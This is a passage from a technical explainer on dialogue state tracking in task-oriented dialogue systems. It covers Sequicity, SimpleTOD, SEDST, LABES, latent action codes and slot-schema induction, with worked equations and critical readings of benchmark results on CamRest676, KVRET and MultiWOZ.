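$$R_t = \text{seq2seq}(B_{t-1}R_{t-1}U_t \mid B_t, k_t) \qquad \text{(4b)}$$

"Seq2seq" is an encoder and decoder that turn one sequence of words into another. The terms after the bar are extra inputs to the decoder, and the zeros in the first equation mean it has none yet. Once the span is complete, decoding pauses while ordinary code searches the database for entries that match the values in the information field. The result $k_t$ is a vector of three numbers that indicates whether the search found no match, one match or several. The network attaches this vector to the embedding of each word as it writes the reply.

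In the restaurant example, the spans should develop like this:

| Turn | Previous span | What the user does | New information field | New requested field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | asks for Italian food | Italian | empty |
| 2 | Italian | asks for somewhere cheap | Italian ; cheap | empty |
| 3 | Italian ; cheap | asks for the phone number | Italian ; cheap | phone |
| 4 | Italian ; cheap, with phone requested | switches to French food | French ; cheap | empty |

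After turn 1, the search finds several restaurants, so it makes sense for the system to ask about the price range. On turn 4, the system can get "French" from the new utterance, but it has to get "cheap" from the previous span, because the user last mentioned the price two turns earlier and the previous reply only gave a phone number. If the span had lost "cheap" on turn 3, the system could not recover it on turn 4.

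A second decoder writes the reply. It attends to the words of the new span and not to the conversation, but it starts from the first decoder's last hidden vector, which may carry information that is not in the span.

Both decoders learn from labelled conversations. Lei and colleagues then adjust the reply decoder by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each placeholder that the user's request calls for and −0.1 for every other word. This raised success F1 from 0.834 to 0.854 on CamRest676 and from 0.774 to 0.811 on KVRET. Success F1 measures whether the system supplies the details the user asked for and no others. The entity match rate stayed the same, as expected if the spans didn't change.

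### How the decoder copies words

A decoder normally picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, which for CamRest676 has 800 words. That would bring back the problem of the fixed list. Sequicity avoids it by adapting CopyNet, a design from *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016) that can also pick words from the input. For position $j$ in the span, the network adds the probability of generating word $v$ from the vocabulary to the probability of copying it from the input $X$:

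$$P_j(v) = P_j^g(v) + P_j^c(v), \qquad P_j^c(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i:\,x_i = v} e^{\psi(x_i)}, \qquad \psi(x_i) = \sigma(h_i^\top W_c)\, h_j$$

The vector $h_i$ is the encoder's hidden vector for input word $x_i$, and $h_j$ is the decoder's current hidden vector. $W_c$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "Eritrean" is not in the vocabulary but occurs once in the user's sentence. Suppose also that its term $e^{\psi}$ is 12, the terms for the other input words add up to 3, and the terms for the vocabulary add up to 5. Then $Z$ is 20, and the decoder writes "Eritrean" with probability 12/20, or 0.6.

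A network can give a high copying score to a word it has never seen because $h_i$ also carries information about the surrounding words. The network can learn that whatever comes between "I would like" and "food" belongs in the span.

Lei and colleagues tested how systems handle unfamiliar slot values by adding the suffix "unk" to the values in part of the test data, which turned "Chinese" into a word that was not in the training data. Sequicity still performed well when they altered every value, while the Cambridge restaurant system failed completely. The performance of a version of Sequicity that processes the whole conversation at each turn fell more steeply than that of the original, perhaps because it has more words to choose from.

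This is good evidence that Sequicity can handle new values in familiar sentences. It is weaker evidence that the system can handle users who phrase things differently, because the altered word always appears where the usual one did. If someone asks for a "high end" restaurant, copying produces a value that the database doesn't contain. The network has to generate "expensive" instead, which it needs examples to learn.

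Copying helps with ordinary values too. Without it, Sequicity's entity match rate falls from 0.927 to 0.851 on CamRest676 and from 0.845 to 0.805 on KVRET. Měkota, Gökırmak and Laitoch (2020) rebuilt Sequicity with a transformer in *End to End Dialogue Transformer*. Copying raised the rebuilt system's success F1 from 0.710 to 0.770, still below the original's 0.854.

### What the comparison without the span measures

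Lei and colleagues report these entity match rates:

| System | CamRest676 | KVRET |
|---|---|---|
| Sequicity | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| Sequicity without the belief span | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Cambridge restaurant system | 0.904 | 0.724 |

The CamRest676 test set has only 136 conversations, so Sequicity's lead over the Cambridge restaurant system there is about three conversations. On KVRET, which has 302 test conversations, the lead is about 37. Lei and colleagues attribute the larger lead on KVRET to the drivers' more varied language, which makes delexicalization harder.

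The version without the belief span still generates slot values for the database search, but it works them out afresh from the whole conversation on every turn instead of updating the previous span. A person could read those values and compare them with a label, so this version also has an explicit state that can be checked. Lei and colleagues take the second row as proof that belief spans are necessary, but the comparison measures only the benefit of carrying the state forward. That benefit was about 5 conversations out of 136 on CamRest676 and about 66 out of 302 on KVRET. Carrying the state forward also cut training time on CamRest676 from 22.9 to 7.3 minutes.

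On KVRET, carrying the state forward mattered more than copying. A version with the span but without copying scored 0.805, while a version with copying but without the span scored 0.628. On CamRest676, copying mattered more. The version with only the span scored 0.851, and the version with only copying scored 0.888. The benefit of the span may also depend on the size of the network. Sequicity's hidden vectors have only 50 numbers each, and a network that small may do poorly on long conversations that a larger one could handle.

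### Values without slot names

Sequicity's information field contains "Italian" and "cheap" but doesn't label which is the food and which is the price range. Lei and colleagues argue that the search needs only the values. This is mostly true for a restaurant database, since "cheap" can hardly be a cuisine, but the missing labels cause problems when the user changes their mind.

Lei and colleagues discuss three situations. In the first, the user says they no longer want Japanese food and would like French now. Lei and colleagues treat this as a complete change of mind, so the correct span contains only "French". The system can learn to drop everything else if the training labels do so. (The restaurant example follows a different labelling convention, in which "cheap" survives the switch.) In the second, the system has just replied that there are no Japanese restaurants, and it can learn to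 treat this reply as a cue to replace the value. In the third, which covers the remaining cases, the system may not be able to tell which value to replace, and Lei and colleagues expect it to write both.

For those cases, a clean-up script runs after every turn and looks up each value in a predefined table of slot names and values. If the span reads "Italian ; cheap ; French", the script identifies Italian and French as foods and keeps the one from the user's latest utterance. But if the user switches from Italian to Eritrean food and Eritrean isn't in the table, the script can't detect the conflict. Both values then stay in the span, and a search for a restaurant that matches both will probably find nothing. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that Sequicity would need another classifier to work out the slot names in this case.

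The same weakness may explain a sample reply in Měkota and colleagues' paper. When a user asks for Afghan food in the centre of town, Sequicity answers that there are no restaurants serving "centre food". The paper doesn't include the span, but if it was "afghan ; centre", it gave the reply decoder no indication of which word was the food.

Shu, Molino and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly-Structured Model for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, add that a single sequence creates artificial dependencies between slots, because the decoder conditions each value on the ones before it. If "italian ; expensive" is common in the training data, the decoder may write "expensive" after "italian" even though the user asked for a moderate price. In a travel system, it can also be unclear whether an airport in the sequence is the departure or the destination. Their system runs a separate copying decoder for each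 informable slot. The decoders share most of their weights and start from the same encoder vector, but each has its own start symbol, and none receives the others' output. The system needs a list of slots in advance but not a list of values, so it can copy an unlisted value such as "Eritrean" into the food slot.

When a system covers several domains, a value needs a domain as well as a slot name. Luong Chi and Le-Hong (2019), in *Towards Task-Oriented Dialogue in Mixed Domains*, interleaved weather and navigation turns from KVRET and ran Sequicity on them. In one conversation, the driver asks for the fastest route home and later names Cleveland when answering a question about the weather. The span then reads "cleveland". On the next turn, the driver asks for the address, meaning home, but the span still reads "cleveland" and the system gives an address for Cleveland.

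A reader can see from this span why the reply is wrong, which was not possible with the plain network that gave a driver the address of a Safeway. The span also shows a flaw in the design. According to the labels, the correct span on the weather turn is just "cleveland", and on the next turn it is "home" and "fastest". Sequicity's only inputs are the previous span, the previous reply and the new question, and none of these mentions home, so even a network that had made no mistakes so far could only have guessed it.

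Sequicity got 56.4% of values right overall on the mixed conversations, compared with 90.8% for a classifier-based tracker designed for several domains. Real drivers probably don't switch between topics so abruptly, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

Two other 2019 papers write the missing names into the sequence. One of them, *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, points out that a time could belong to a restaurant reservation or to a taxi, so its span gives the domain first and then each slot with its value. In the paper's example, 18:00 appears under the restaurant domain as the reservation time, and 20:00 under the taxi domain as the departure time. The system can also tell which domain the user is talking about by checking which part of the span has just changed.

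*Scalable and Accurate Dialogue State Tracking via Hierarchical Sequence Generation* (2019) treats the state as nested, with slots inside each domain and values inside each slot. It objects to the common assumption that a slot can have only one value. Sequicity's clean-up script is built on this assumption, so it would have no good way to keep both values if a user said that either Italian or French would be fine.

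### One sequence for the whole turn

SimpleTOD, which Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, built on the general-purpose language model GPT-2, does away with separate decoders. Each training example is one long sequence with five parts:

| Part | Contents | In the restaurant example, after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| History | every utterance so far | from the request for Italian food to the switch to French |
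| State | domain, slot name and value for each constraint | restaurant food French, restaurant price range cheap |
| Database result | number of matches, sometimes booking status | 2 matches |
| Action | domain, type of action and slot | restaurant inform name |
| Reply | template with placeholders | NAME_SLOT is a cheap French restaurant |

The model learns to predict every word $x_i$ of the sequence from the words before it, by minimizing

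$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

During a conversation, the model reads the history and writes the state, followed by an end marker. The program then pauses the model, searches the database, appends the result and lets the model continue with the action and the reply. The order is the same as in Sequicity, but the same weights now produce the state, the action and the reply, and the reply can draw directly on the history as well as the state.

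Removing the markers between the parts, along with those that separate the user's words from the system's, lowers joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ from 55.8% to 16.8%. Prior training on general text matters just as much. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues started from random weights instead, the smaller of their two models reached only 16.5%. Using a single text sequence made this prior training easy to use, because GPT-2 had already learned to predict the next word.

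SimpleTOD reads the whole conversation at every turn and doesn't take its previous state as input, so an early mistake doesn't have to persist. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe cases in which the model corrected its state once later turns had given it more context. Sequicity could do this only if the missing value came up again in the latest exchange. The two systems differ in size, prior training and test data, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better. But SimpleTOD's success suggests that the Sequicity version that reread everything did poorly more because its network was small than because of a general problem with rereading. Rereading also makes the input longer, and SimpleTOD cuts off anything beyond 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

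The database result was less useful than its place in the format suggests. On MultiWOZ 2.1, the system offered a suitable item 83.4% of the time when the model was given the number of matches. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues left the database result out, the figure was 85%, even though the model had no information about whether the search had found anything. They attribute this to mismatches between the labelled states and the database, such as different spellings of a restaurant's name.

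### Schema descriptions and function calls

A model trained on SimpleTOD's format learns the slot names from its training data. If a company adds a service with new slots, the model has no examples to learn them from. Feng, Wang and Li (2020), in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Approach to Dialogue State Tracking*, therefore give the tracker a schema, which is a set of written descriptions of the available intents (what the user is trying to do), slots and values. The decoder doesn't write words. It produces a sequence of pointers, each of which refers either to an item in the schema or to a word in the conversation. It scores each candidate $w$ by comparing its own hidden vector $h_t$ with the candidate's vector $k_w$:

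$$z_w = q^\top \tanh(U_1 h_t + U_2 k_w), \qquad P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(z_{w'})}$$

where $q$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are learned. For a slot with a fixed set of values, such as price range, the decoder can point to "expensive" in the schema even if the user said "high end". For an open-ended slot such as a restaurant's name, it points to the user's own words. Since $k_w$ comes from a description, the tracker can handle a slot that it never saw in training, and it can't invent a slot that doesn't exist. Ordinary code then replaces the pointers with the words they refer to, which gives a readable list of slots and values.

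*End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling with Semi-Structured Knowledge Management* (2021) writes domains, slots and values in a text span modelled on Sequicity's, and extends the state to include requests that the system has to answer from documents.

Assistants built on today's large language models often write similar information as a function call, such as `find_restaurant(food="French", price_range="cheap")`. The function's name corresponds to the intent and its arguments to the slots. The developer describes each function and argument in the model's instructions, much like a schema, and a program can reject a call with an unknown argument before it runs. But a function call records only one action, and the model may not write one on every turn. When the user in the restaurant example asks for a phone number that an earlier search has already returned, the assistant can answer without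 a new call. If the user then mentions wanting somewhere quiet and the function has no argument for noise, that preference remains only in the conversation.

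## Can a readable state be learned without labelled examples?

Sequicity and its successors learn to write their states by training on conversations in which people have labelled every turn. Many companies have only unlabelled transcripts of customers talking to human agents. Jin and colleagues designed their semi-supervised explicit dialogue state tracker (SEDST), an alternative to latent states, for this situation. It can train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled conversations, or on unlabelled ones alone.

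SEDST relies on people's tendency to repeat each other's important words. If a user asks for a French restaurant and the agent replies that Côte Brasserie is a French restaurant, the word "French" is probably worth recording.

### Copying from utterance to state to reply

Like Sequicity, SEDST writes a state span $S_t$ and then a reply $R_t$, and it can copy words as well as generate them. Jin and colleagues call each copying route a copy flow. One runs from the previous reply and the new utterance ($R_{t-1}U_t$) to the state, another from the previous state to the new one, and a third from the state to the reply. For the word in position $j$, the probabilities add up like this:

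$$p_j(S_t) = p_j^{g}(S_t) + p_j^{c(S_{t-1})}(S_t) + p_j^{c(R_{t-1}U_t)}(S_t), \qquad p_j(R_t) = p_j^{g}(R_t) + p_j^{c(S_t)}(R_t)$$

$g$ stands for generating and $c(X)$ for copying from $X$. In the restaurant example, after the user switches to French food, the reply can therefore copy "French" and "cheap" from the state.

If the previous state has a label, it is a known sequence of words during training. If it has none, the network has only its own guess, which consists of a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position. SEDST copies from these distributions directly:

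$$p^{c(X)}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i p_i(v)\, e^{\psi_i}$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability that position $i$ of $X$ holds word $v$, and $\psi_i$ is the score for copying from that position. Suppose the first position of the previous state holds "Italian" with probability 0.8 and "Indian" with probability 0.2, and the second certainly holds "cheap". Suppose also that $e^{\psi}$ is 10 for the first position and 5 for the second, and that the terms for all other sources add up to 5. Then $Z$ is 20, and the network copies "Italian" with probability $0.8 \times 10/20 = 0.4$, "Indian" with probability 0.1 and "cheap" with probability 0.25.

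If the network had to choose "Italian" before copying, the choice would interrupt training just as a database query does. Copying from the distribution over words avoids this, but the distribution can carry information that its most likely word doesn't show.

### A second network with access to the reply

In a live conversation, the system has to write the state before the reply exists. Jin and colleagues call the network that does this the prior network, $P$. For training they add a posterior network, $Q$, which has the same structure and its own weights but also receives the reply that the human agent gave. Since that reply often repeats the user's constraints, the posterior network has an easier task. Training then pulls the prior network's word distributions towards the posterior network's, a technique called posterior regularization. (VHRED trains its random vector with a similar pair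 of networks, but SEDST's distributions are over words.)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Suppose the choice is between French, Italian and Chinese. The posterior network has read a reply about French restaurants and gives them probabilities $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, while the prior network gives $p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. Then

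$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.7 \ln \tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.392 - 0.139 - 0.069 \approx 0.18$$

The divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If training changes the prior network's output to $(0.6, 0.25, 0.15)$, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

When some conversations have labels, the whole system minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\sum_{\text{all}} \log P(R_t \mid R_{t-1}, U_t, S_t) \;-\; \sum_{\text{labelled}} \log \big[P(S_t)\, Q(S_t)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

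with the inputs of $P(S_t)$ and $Q(S_t)$ left out for brevity. The first term rewards the system for predicting the human agent's reply, and the second rewards both networks for writing the labelled state. The third applies the KL penalty at every position $i$ of the unlabelled states. Its weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the restaurant and in-car experiments.

With no labels at all, the posterior network has no correct states to learn from. Jin and colleagues give it a different task, which is to write a span $\hat S_t$ and then reconstruct the exchange from it:

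$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\sum \log P(R_t \mid R_{t-1}, U_t, S_t) \;-\; \sum \log Q(R_{t-1}, U_t, R_t \mid \hat S_t) \;+\; \lambda \sum \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

An exchange about French restaurants is harder to reconstruct from a span that omits "French", so the posterior network learns to keep such words and the prior network learns to predict them.

### How much the unlabelled conversations help

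Jin and colleagues report these results for SEDST:

| Share of states labelled | CamRest676, joint goal accuracy | CamRest676, entity match rate | KVRET, joint goal accuracy | KVRET, entity match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| 25% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 75.8% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| 100% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

SEDST, trained with half the labels, has higher joint goal accuracy than the Cambridge restaurant system trained with all of them. The Cambridge system scored 92.1% on CamRest676 and 75.0% on KVRET.

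Most of this accuracy comes from the labels. On CamRest676, SEDST gets the whole state right at 82.7% of turns when trained only on a labelled quarter of the training data, roughly 400 turns. Adding the unlabelled conversations raises accuracy by 4.0 percentage points. When half the data is labelled, they add 4.9 points. On KVRET, they add 3.1 points with a quarter labelled and 2.4 points with half labelled.

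When the model is trained on CamRest676 without labels, posterior regularization improves entity match rate much more than joint goal accuracy. Removing it lowers entity match rate from 64.9% to 42.2% and joint goal accuracy only from 68.4% to 67.9%. Since entity match rate also depends on the placeholders in the replies, the technique may have improved the replies more than the states.

*A Probabilistic End-To-End Task-Oriented Dialog Model with Latent Belief States* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2020) reports much lower joint goal accuracies for SEDST than Jin and colleagues do, using the same code. On CamRest676, they are 65.1%, 79.5% and 88.1% with 25%, 50% and 100% of the labels. Unlabelled conversations added only about one point on CamRest676, but 5.8 points on KVRET when a quarter of the data was labelled. Jin and colleagues leave out turns in which the user only says thank you, which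 might explain part of the difference between the two papers. Entity match rates were much closer, at 83.0% and 91.1% with 25% and 50% of the labels. Unlabelled conversations seem to help SEDST, but it is hard to say by how much.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different model, LABES, which treats the states as hidden variables that have to explain the replies. It assigns the following probability to the states $b$ and replies $r$ of a conversation:

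$$p(b_{1:T}, r_{1:T} \mid u_{1:T}) = \prod_t p(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, c_t)\; p(r_t \mid c_t, b_t, d_t)$$

Here $u$ stands for the user's utterances, $c_t$ for the latest exchange and $d_t$ for the number of database matches. A posterior network again proposes states using the reply. Unlike SEDST, LABES passes actual words from the state to the reply decoder. It uses the word probabilities only to calculate weight updates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is biased but find that it works well. LABES also has a named place for every slot.

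On CamRest676, adding unlabelled conversations to the training data raised LABES's joint goal accuracy from 68.8% to 77.5% with a quarter of the labels, and from 83.3% to 89.7% with half. A simpler method, in which the trained tracker labels the remaining conversations and the system learns to reply from those labels, reached 74.1% and 86.3%. On the larger MultiWOZ dataset, LABES scored 49.5% with half the labels and 50.1% with all of them, so labelling about 30,000 more states added 0.6 points.

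Zhang and colleagues' examples suggest that the unlabelled conversations help LABES recognise when a user has no preference. When the system asks whether the part of town matters and the user says "I don't care", the version trained only on labelled conversations records nothing, while the semi-supervised version records the area as "dontcare". But LABES always trains on labelled states first, partly to learn special values such as "dontcare", and Zhang and colleagues don't test it without any labels.

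### The value list behind the unlabelled scores

SEDST's 68.4% on CamRest676 without labels depends on filtering its output before scoring. A tracker normally learns from labelled states when to stop writing. Without them, SEDST can't produce an end marker, so it always writes a fixed number of different words, eight on this dataset. Jin and colleagues then kept only the words on the dataset's list of possible slot values.

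In the one conversation the paper prints from this setting, the user asks for a German restaurant in the west of town, and the state is "german west". There is no such restaurant, so the user asks about Italian food, and the state changes to "italian west". These spans have two words, so the filter presumably removed the other six. Without the filter, joint goal accuracy would be close to zero, because a restaurant state has at most three values and nearly every eight-word span would contain extra words.

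Jin and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that the systems they compare SEDST with are also limited to a fixed set of values. That is a fair point, and any company with a restaurant database can produce such a list without labelling a single conversation. But the list largely determines which words count as constraints. Jin and colleagues don't compare SEDST with a simple program that searches the user's messages for listed values and keeps the latest one for each slot, so we can't tell how much of the 68.4% comes from the neural network. The German example does suggest that SEDST learned something about updating, since it dropped "german" and kept "west".

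### Whether readable words say what the user wants

The Ubuntu conversations, in which people help each other with a computer operating system, have no slots and no list of values. SEDST writes five words per turn there, with no filter. On the embedding measures that Jin and colleagues also used for JD.com, its replies resemble the human ones more than those of the latent systems do:

| System | Average | Greedy | Extrema |
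|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED | 0.534 | 0.403 | 0.306 |
| HVMN | 0.558 | 0.423 | 0.322 |
| SEDST without posterior regularization | 0.586 | 0.438 | 0.330 |
| SEDST | 0.609 | 0.451 | 0.337 |

On JD.com, SEDST's advantage was small and didn't extend to all three measures, although Jin and colleagues write that it beats VHRED and HVMN on all the datasets.

These scores measure the replies, so we have to read the states to judge them. In one conversation, someone who had set their MySQL database to be remote reports that nothing can access it anymore. SEDST's state is "remote would anymore mysql access". A reader can tell that the topic is remote access to MySQL, but not whether the person wants to set it up, restore it or turn it off. "French ; cheap" is clearer because the designers of a restaurant system defined each word in the span as a requirement. Nobody has defined what a word in the Ubuntu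 span means, so no label could show that the span is wrong.

The odd choice of words is explained by the training objective, which rewards spans from which the network can reconstruct the exchange. "Would" and "anymore" may help with that even though they reveal little about the user's goal. Jin and colleagues write that the tracker avoids generic words like "the" and "is". It avoids them in this span, but later spans in the same conversation include "I", "says", "How" and "thats".

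It is unclear whose wishes the state records. The helper answers the first message with "is it running?", and on the next turn SEDST treats this question as the user's utterance and writes the state "running I says mysql access". The system therefore takes the helper's role on one turn and the role of the person with the problem on the next. The spans in its states are better described as keywords for predicting the next message.

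Jin and colleagues measured what share of the state words that were new to the conversation also appeared in the human reply. For SEDST the share was 14.7% on Ubuntu and 40.6% on JD.com, against 5.5% and 32.6% for DAWnet, a system that chooses keywords before it replies. This is evidence that SEDST's state predicts words in the reply, but a word can appear in the reply without being something the user asked for.

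Copying keeps a word the same from the utterance to the state to the reply. In a network that only generated words, the state decoder could write "Italian" whenever the user wanted French food, and the reply decoder could learn to translate it back. Without labels, the training objective would not penalize this. SEDST can also generate state words from its vocabulary, so the same mismatch remains possible for those words.

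### Numbered states that people name afterwards

Some researchers let the model learn its own small set of symbols and ask people to name them after training. In *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018) represent each utterance with three variables that take five values each, so "How are you?" might become 1-4-2. They call these codes latent actions. The network that assigns them takes only the utterance as input, not the conversation before it, so that a code means the same thing regardless of context.

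Models of this kind tend to ignore their hidden variables, a problem that VHRED's designers also had to work around. Zhao and colleagues trace it to the usual penalty in variational training, which they split into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))\big] = I(Z, X) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z))$$

$I(Z, X)$, the mutual information, measures how much the code $z$ reveals about the utterance $x$. The usual penalty includes this term, so it discourages the model from putting information into the code. Zhao and colleagues remove the mutual information term and keep the other, which only encourages the model to use all its codes.

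To find out what the codes meant on KVRET, two experts read five utterances for each code and gave it a name. Other people then saw the name with five different utterances and selected the ones that fitted. The match rate was 71.3% for a model trained to reconstruct the utterance and 74.9% for one trained to predict the neighbouring utterances, so anyone relying on the names would often be misled. The names are also broad. One code, called "requests", covers both "find nearest coffee shop" and a question about rain, so it doesn't show what the driver is looking for.

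The Latent State Tracking Network of Madan and colleagues, which put requests about lights and wipers in the same numbered state, uses numbers for the dialogue state itself:

$$p(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid z_{i-1}, x_i)\; p(y_i \mid z_i)$$

The state $z_i$ is a number from 1 to $K$, with $K$ up to 128. It depends on the previous state and the user's utterance $x_i$, and the reply $y_i$ depends only on the state. Training uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between working out which states best explain the observed replies and adjusting the network to make those states and replies more likely.

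People can then work out what a state's number means from the replies it produces and the utterances that lead to it. On KVRET, state 14 produces replies that give the time of an event. Drivers who open a conversation by asking when an event is reach this state, so Madan and colleagues label these utterances "request_event_time". The state number alone determines what the system says.

But we can't tell from the number which food a user wants. Before training, Madan and colleagues replace database values with placeholders such as "cuisine_0", so requests for Italian and French food look identical. The states are also too coarse for some requests. If a driver asks for both the date and the time of an event, the system may give only the time, because that is the most likely reply in state 14.

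Hudeček and Dušek (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, combine codes for the system's actions with database queries written in words. Their method needs queries on 24% of turns on average, and they assume that a call centre has logged them. A query such as "italian moderate" explicitly records two constraints, and the call centre's agent produces it during normal work.

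To interpret the codes, a decision tree was trained to predict the system's action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the values of the variables. On CamRest676, its predictions were right 75.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a tree trained on HRED's vectors and 41.7% for always guessing the most common action. An expert who assigned an action to each whole code by hand reached 58.7%.

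That result came from the version of the system without attention to the user's words. With attention, the tree's accuracy fell to 61.6%, because the decoder could get information directly from the utterance and no longer needed the codes. But the system also became far more useful, since 81% of the replies that named a restaurant or other item named the right one, compared with 24% without attention. The codes had room for the type of action but not for particular values, so the decoder got the details that mattered most to the user through attention, in a form nobody could read.

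### Actions written as short word spans

In *Generalizable and Explainable Dialogue Generation via Explicit Action Learning* (Huang, Qi and colleagues, 2020), the model describes each system action in a few words, so people don't have to name codes. If the system asks where a traveller is leaving from, the description might be "request, departure". The model chooses words that have the same effect on a state tracker as the full utterance, so differently worded questions about the departure can get the same description. With only 20% of the MultiWOZ training data, the system supplied everything the user asked for in 61.8% of dialogues, compared with 56.2% for the best system with coded actions. With all the data, the difference was less than a percentage point.

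The descriptions help to locate mistakes. In one example, a user wants to leave from King's Lynn and the system asks where they would like to depart from. The action span contains "request, departure", so the system chose the wrong action. In another, the span contains only "inform, food, area", but the reply asks whether the user has a preferred area, so the system made the mistake when putting the action into words. The descriptions can also be wrong, as when the system gives a restaurant's address but the span contains "area" instead of "address".

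These spans require labelled dialogue states but not labelled actions. The labelled states are used to train the tracker, supply part of the vocabulary, and serve as examples of how concise a description should be. The method therefore reduces the labelling, but people must still define the slots.

### Finding the slots as well

*Dialogue State Induction Using Neural Latent Variable Models* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns to identify what users are looking for at each turn from customer-service records alone. Standard language tools first pick out possible values, such as "Chicago" and "Wednesday", and a latent-variable model then assigns them to slots. A dialogue system that used these states did better than one with no state.

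The second step is harder than it may look. Min and colleagues illustrate it with a traveller who wants a train "out of Chicago" and will be "leaving Dallas on Wednesday". In their example, Chicago becomes the departure and Dallas the destination, but the wording has the traveller leaving both cities, so a human annotator would also have to guess.

Later systems produce slot names as text. Finch, Zhao and Choi (2024), in *Transforming Slot Schema Induction with Generative Dialogue State Inference*, train a model to generate slot names and values that summarize a conversation, and then group similar ones. The names make the states readable, which numbered states are not. The model can name slots in a new domain because it has learned from other domains what a slot usually looks like.

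A company may already have the slot names, because the software its agents use has a written specification. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, start from such a specification and a set of unlabelled conversations. They ask a language model to infer the function call behind each turn, and derive the state from its arguments. The model proposes several candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest value of

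$$p(u \mid b)\; p(b)$$

where $b$ is the proposed change to the state, $u$ is what the user said, and both probabilities also depend on the context. Suppose a user asks for a taxi to the station. The model gives a call without a destination a probability of 0.6 and one with the station as its destination 0.4. But if the user's words have a probability of 0.001 given the first call and 0.02 given the second, the products are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the system keeps the destination. This rule favours a state that accounts for what the user said, whereas SEDST learns largely from what the agent replied.

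King and Flanigan then train a smaller model on the inferred labels, use it to label the conversations again, and train the final system on the result. On MultiWOZ 2.2, the final system offered a suitable item in 78.1% of dialogues and also supplied all the requested details in 68.3%. GPT-3.5, given the specification but no conversations to learn from, scored 40.7% and 26.7%. King and Flanigan's system scored lower when trained on human labels, at 67.9% and 61.7%. Both scores measure the replies, so this doesn't show that the inferred states are more accurate than the human ones. The best system trained on human labels still did better, at 89.5% and 84.2%.

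Results on MultiWOZ have also become hard to interpret because some language models already know its slots. Finch, Josyula and Choi (2025), in *Generative Induction of Dialogue Task Schemas with Streaming Refinement and Simulated Interactions*, asked language models to list the dataset's slots without showing them any of its conversations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed every slot correctly, with no extras. For the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, they recalled 50% and 60% of the slots. A model that already knows the slots doesn't have to discover them from the conversations, even if it is given no labels.

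Their own method builds the list of slots as it reads. At each step, the model receives the slots found so far, fills in those that apply to the conversation, and adds a new one if an important value fits none of them. To stop the list from growing indefinitely, one version deletes any slot that has rarely been filled in recent conversations. The model learns to do this from labelled examples written by language models. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it generated 2,771 simulated conversations, along with their slots and states.

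To build a test that the models could not have memorized, Finch and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10 new scenarios and used the same simulation process to generate the slots. Two of the researchers then corrected the slots by hand. They removed 8 of the 212 slots as nonsensical, clarified 2, and added 4 that a user would have needed to complete the task.

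## How often is the text-span state right?

On restaurant conversations with three slots, SEDST wrote the whole state correctly at up to 96% of turns. On MultiWOZ, which has 30 slots, trained trackers got the whole state right at about half of turns in 2019 and about three quarters in 2026. Part of that rise comes from better labels, because many of the labels first used for scoring were wrong.

### Thirty chances to be wrong

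Joint goal accuracy is a demanding measure when there are 30 slots, because the empty ones have to be right too. Suppose a tracker gets each slot right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The whole state is then right at only 74% of turns:

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

To reach 90%, the tracker would have to get each slot right 99.65% of the time.

*Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) reports that its tracker, TRADE, got 96.92% of individual slots right on MultiWOZ 2.0 but only 48.62% of whole states. If mistakes at that rate were independent, 39% of whole states would have been right, so the mistakes must be concentrated in some turns. TRADE made 0.92 mistakes per turn on average, and about 1.8 in each turn that had any.

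Leaving out the empty slots doesn't make per-slot scores much more useful. According to *Beyond More Context* (2025), one score that covers only active slots is often saturated, meaning that trackers' results are too close to the maximum to tell the trackers apart.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

TRADE generates a value for each slot separately and can copy words from the conversation. The best earlier tracker in Wu and colleagues' comparison relied on a predefined list of values and scored 36.3%.

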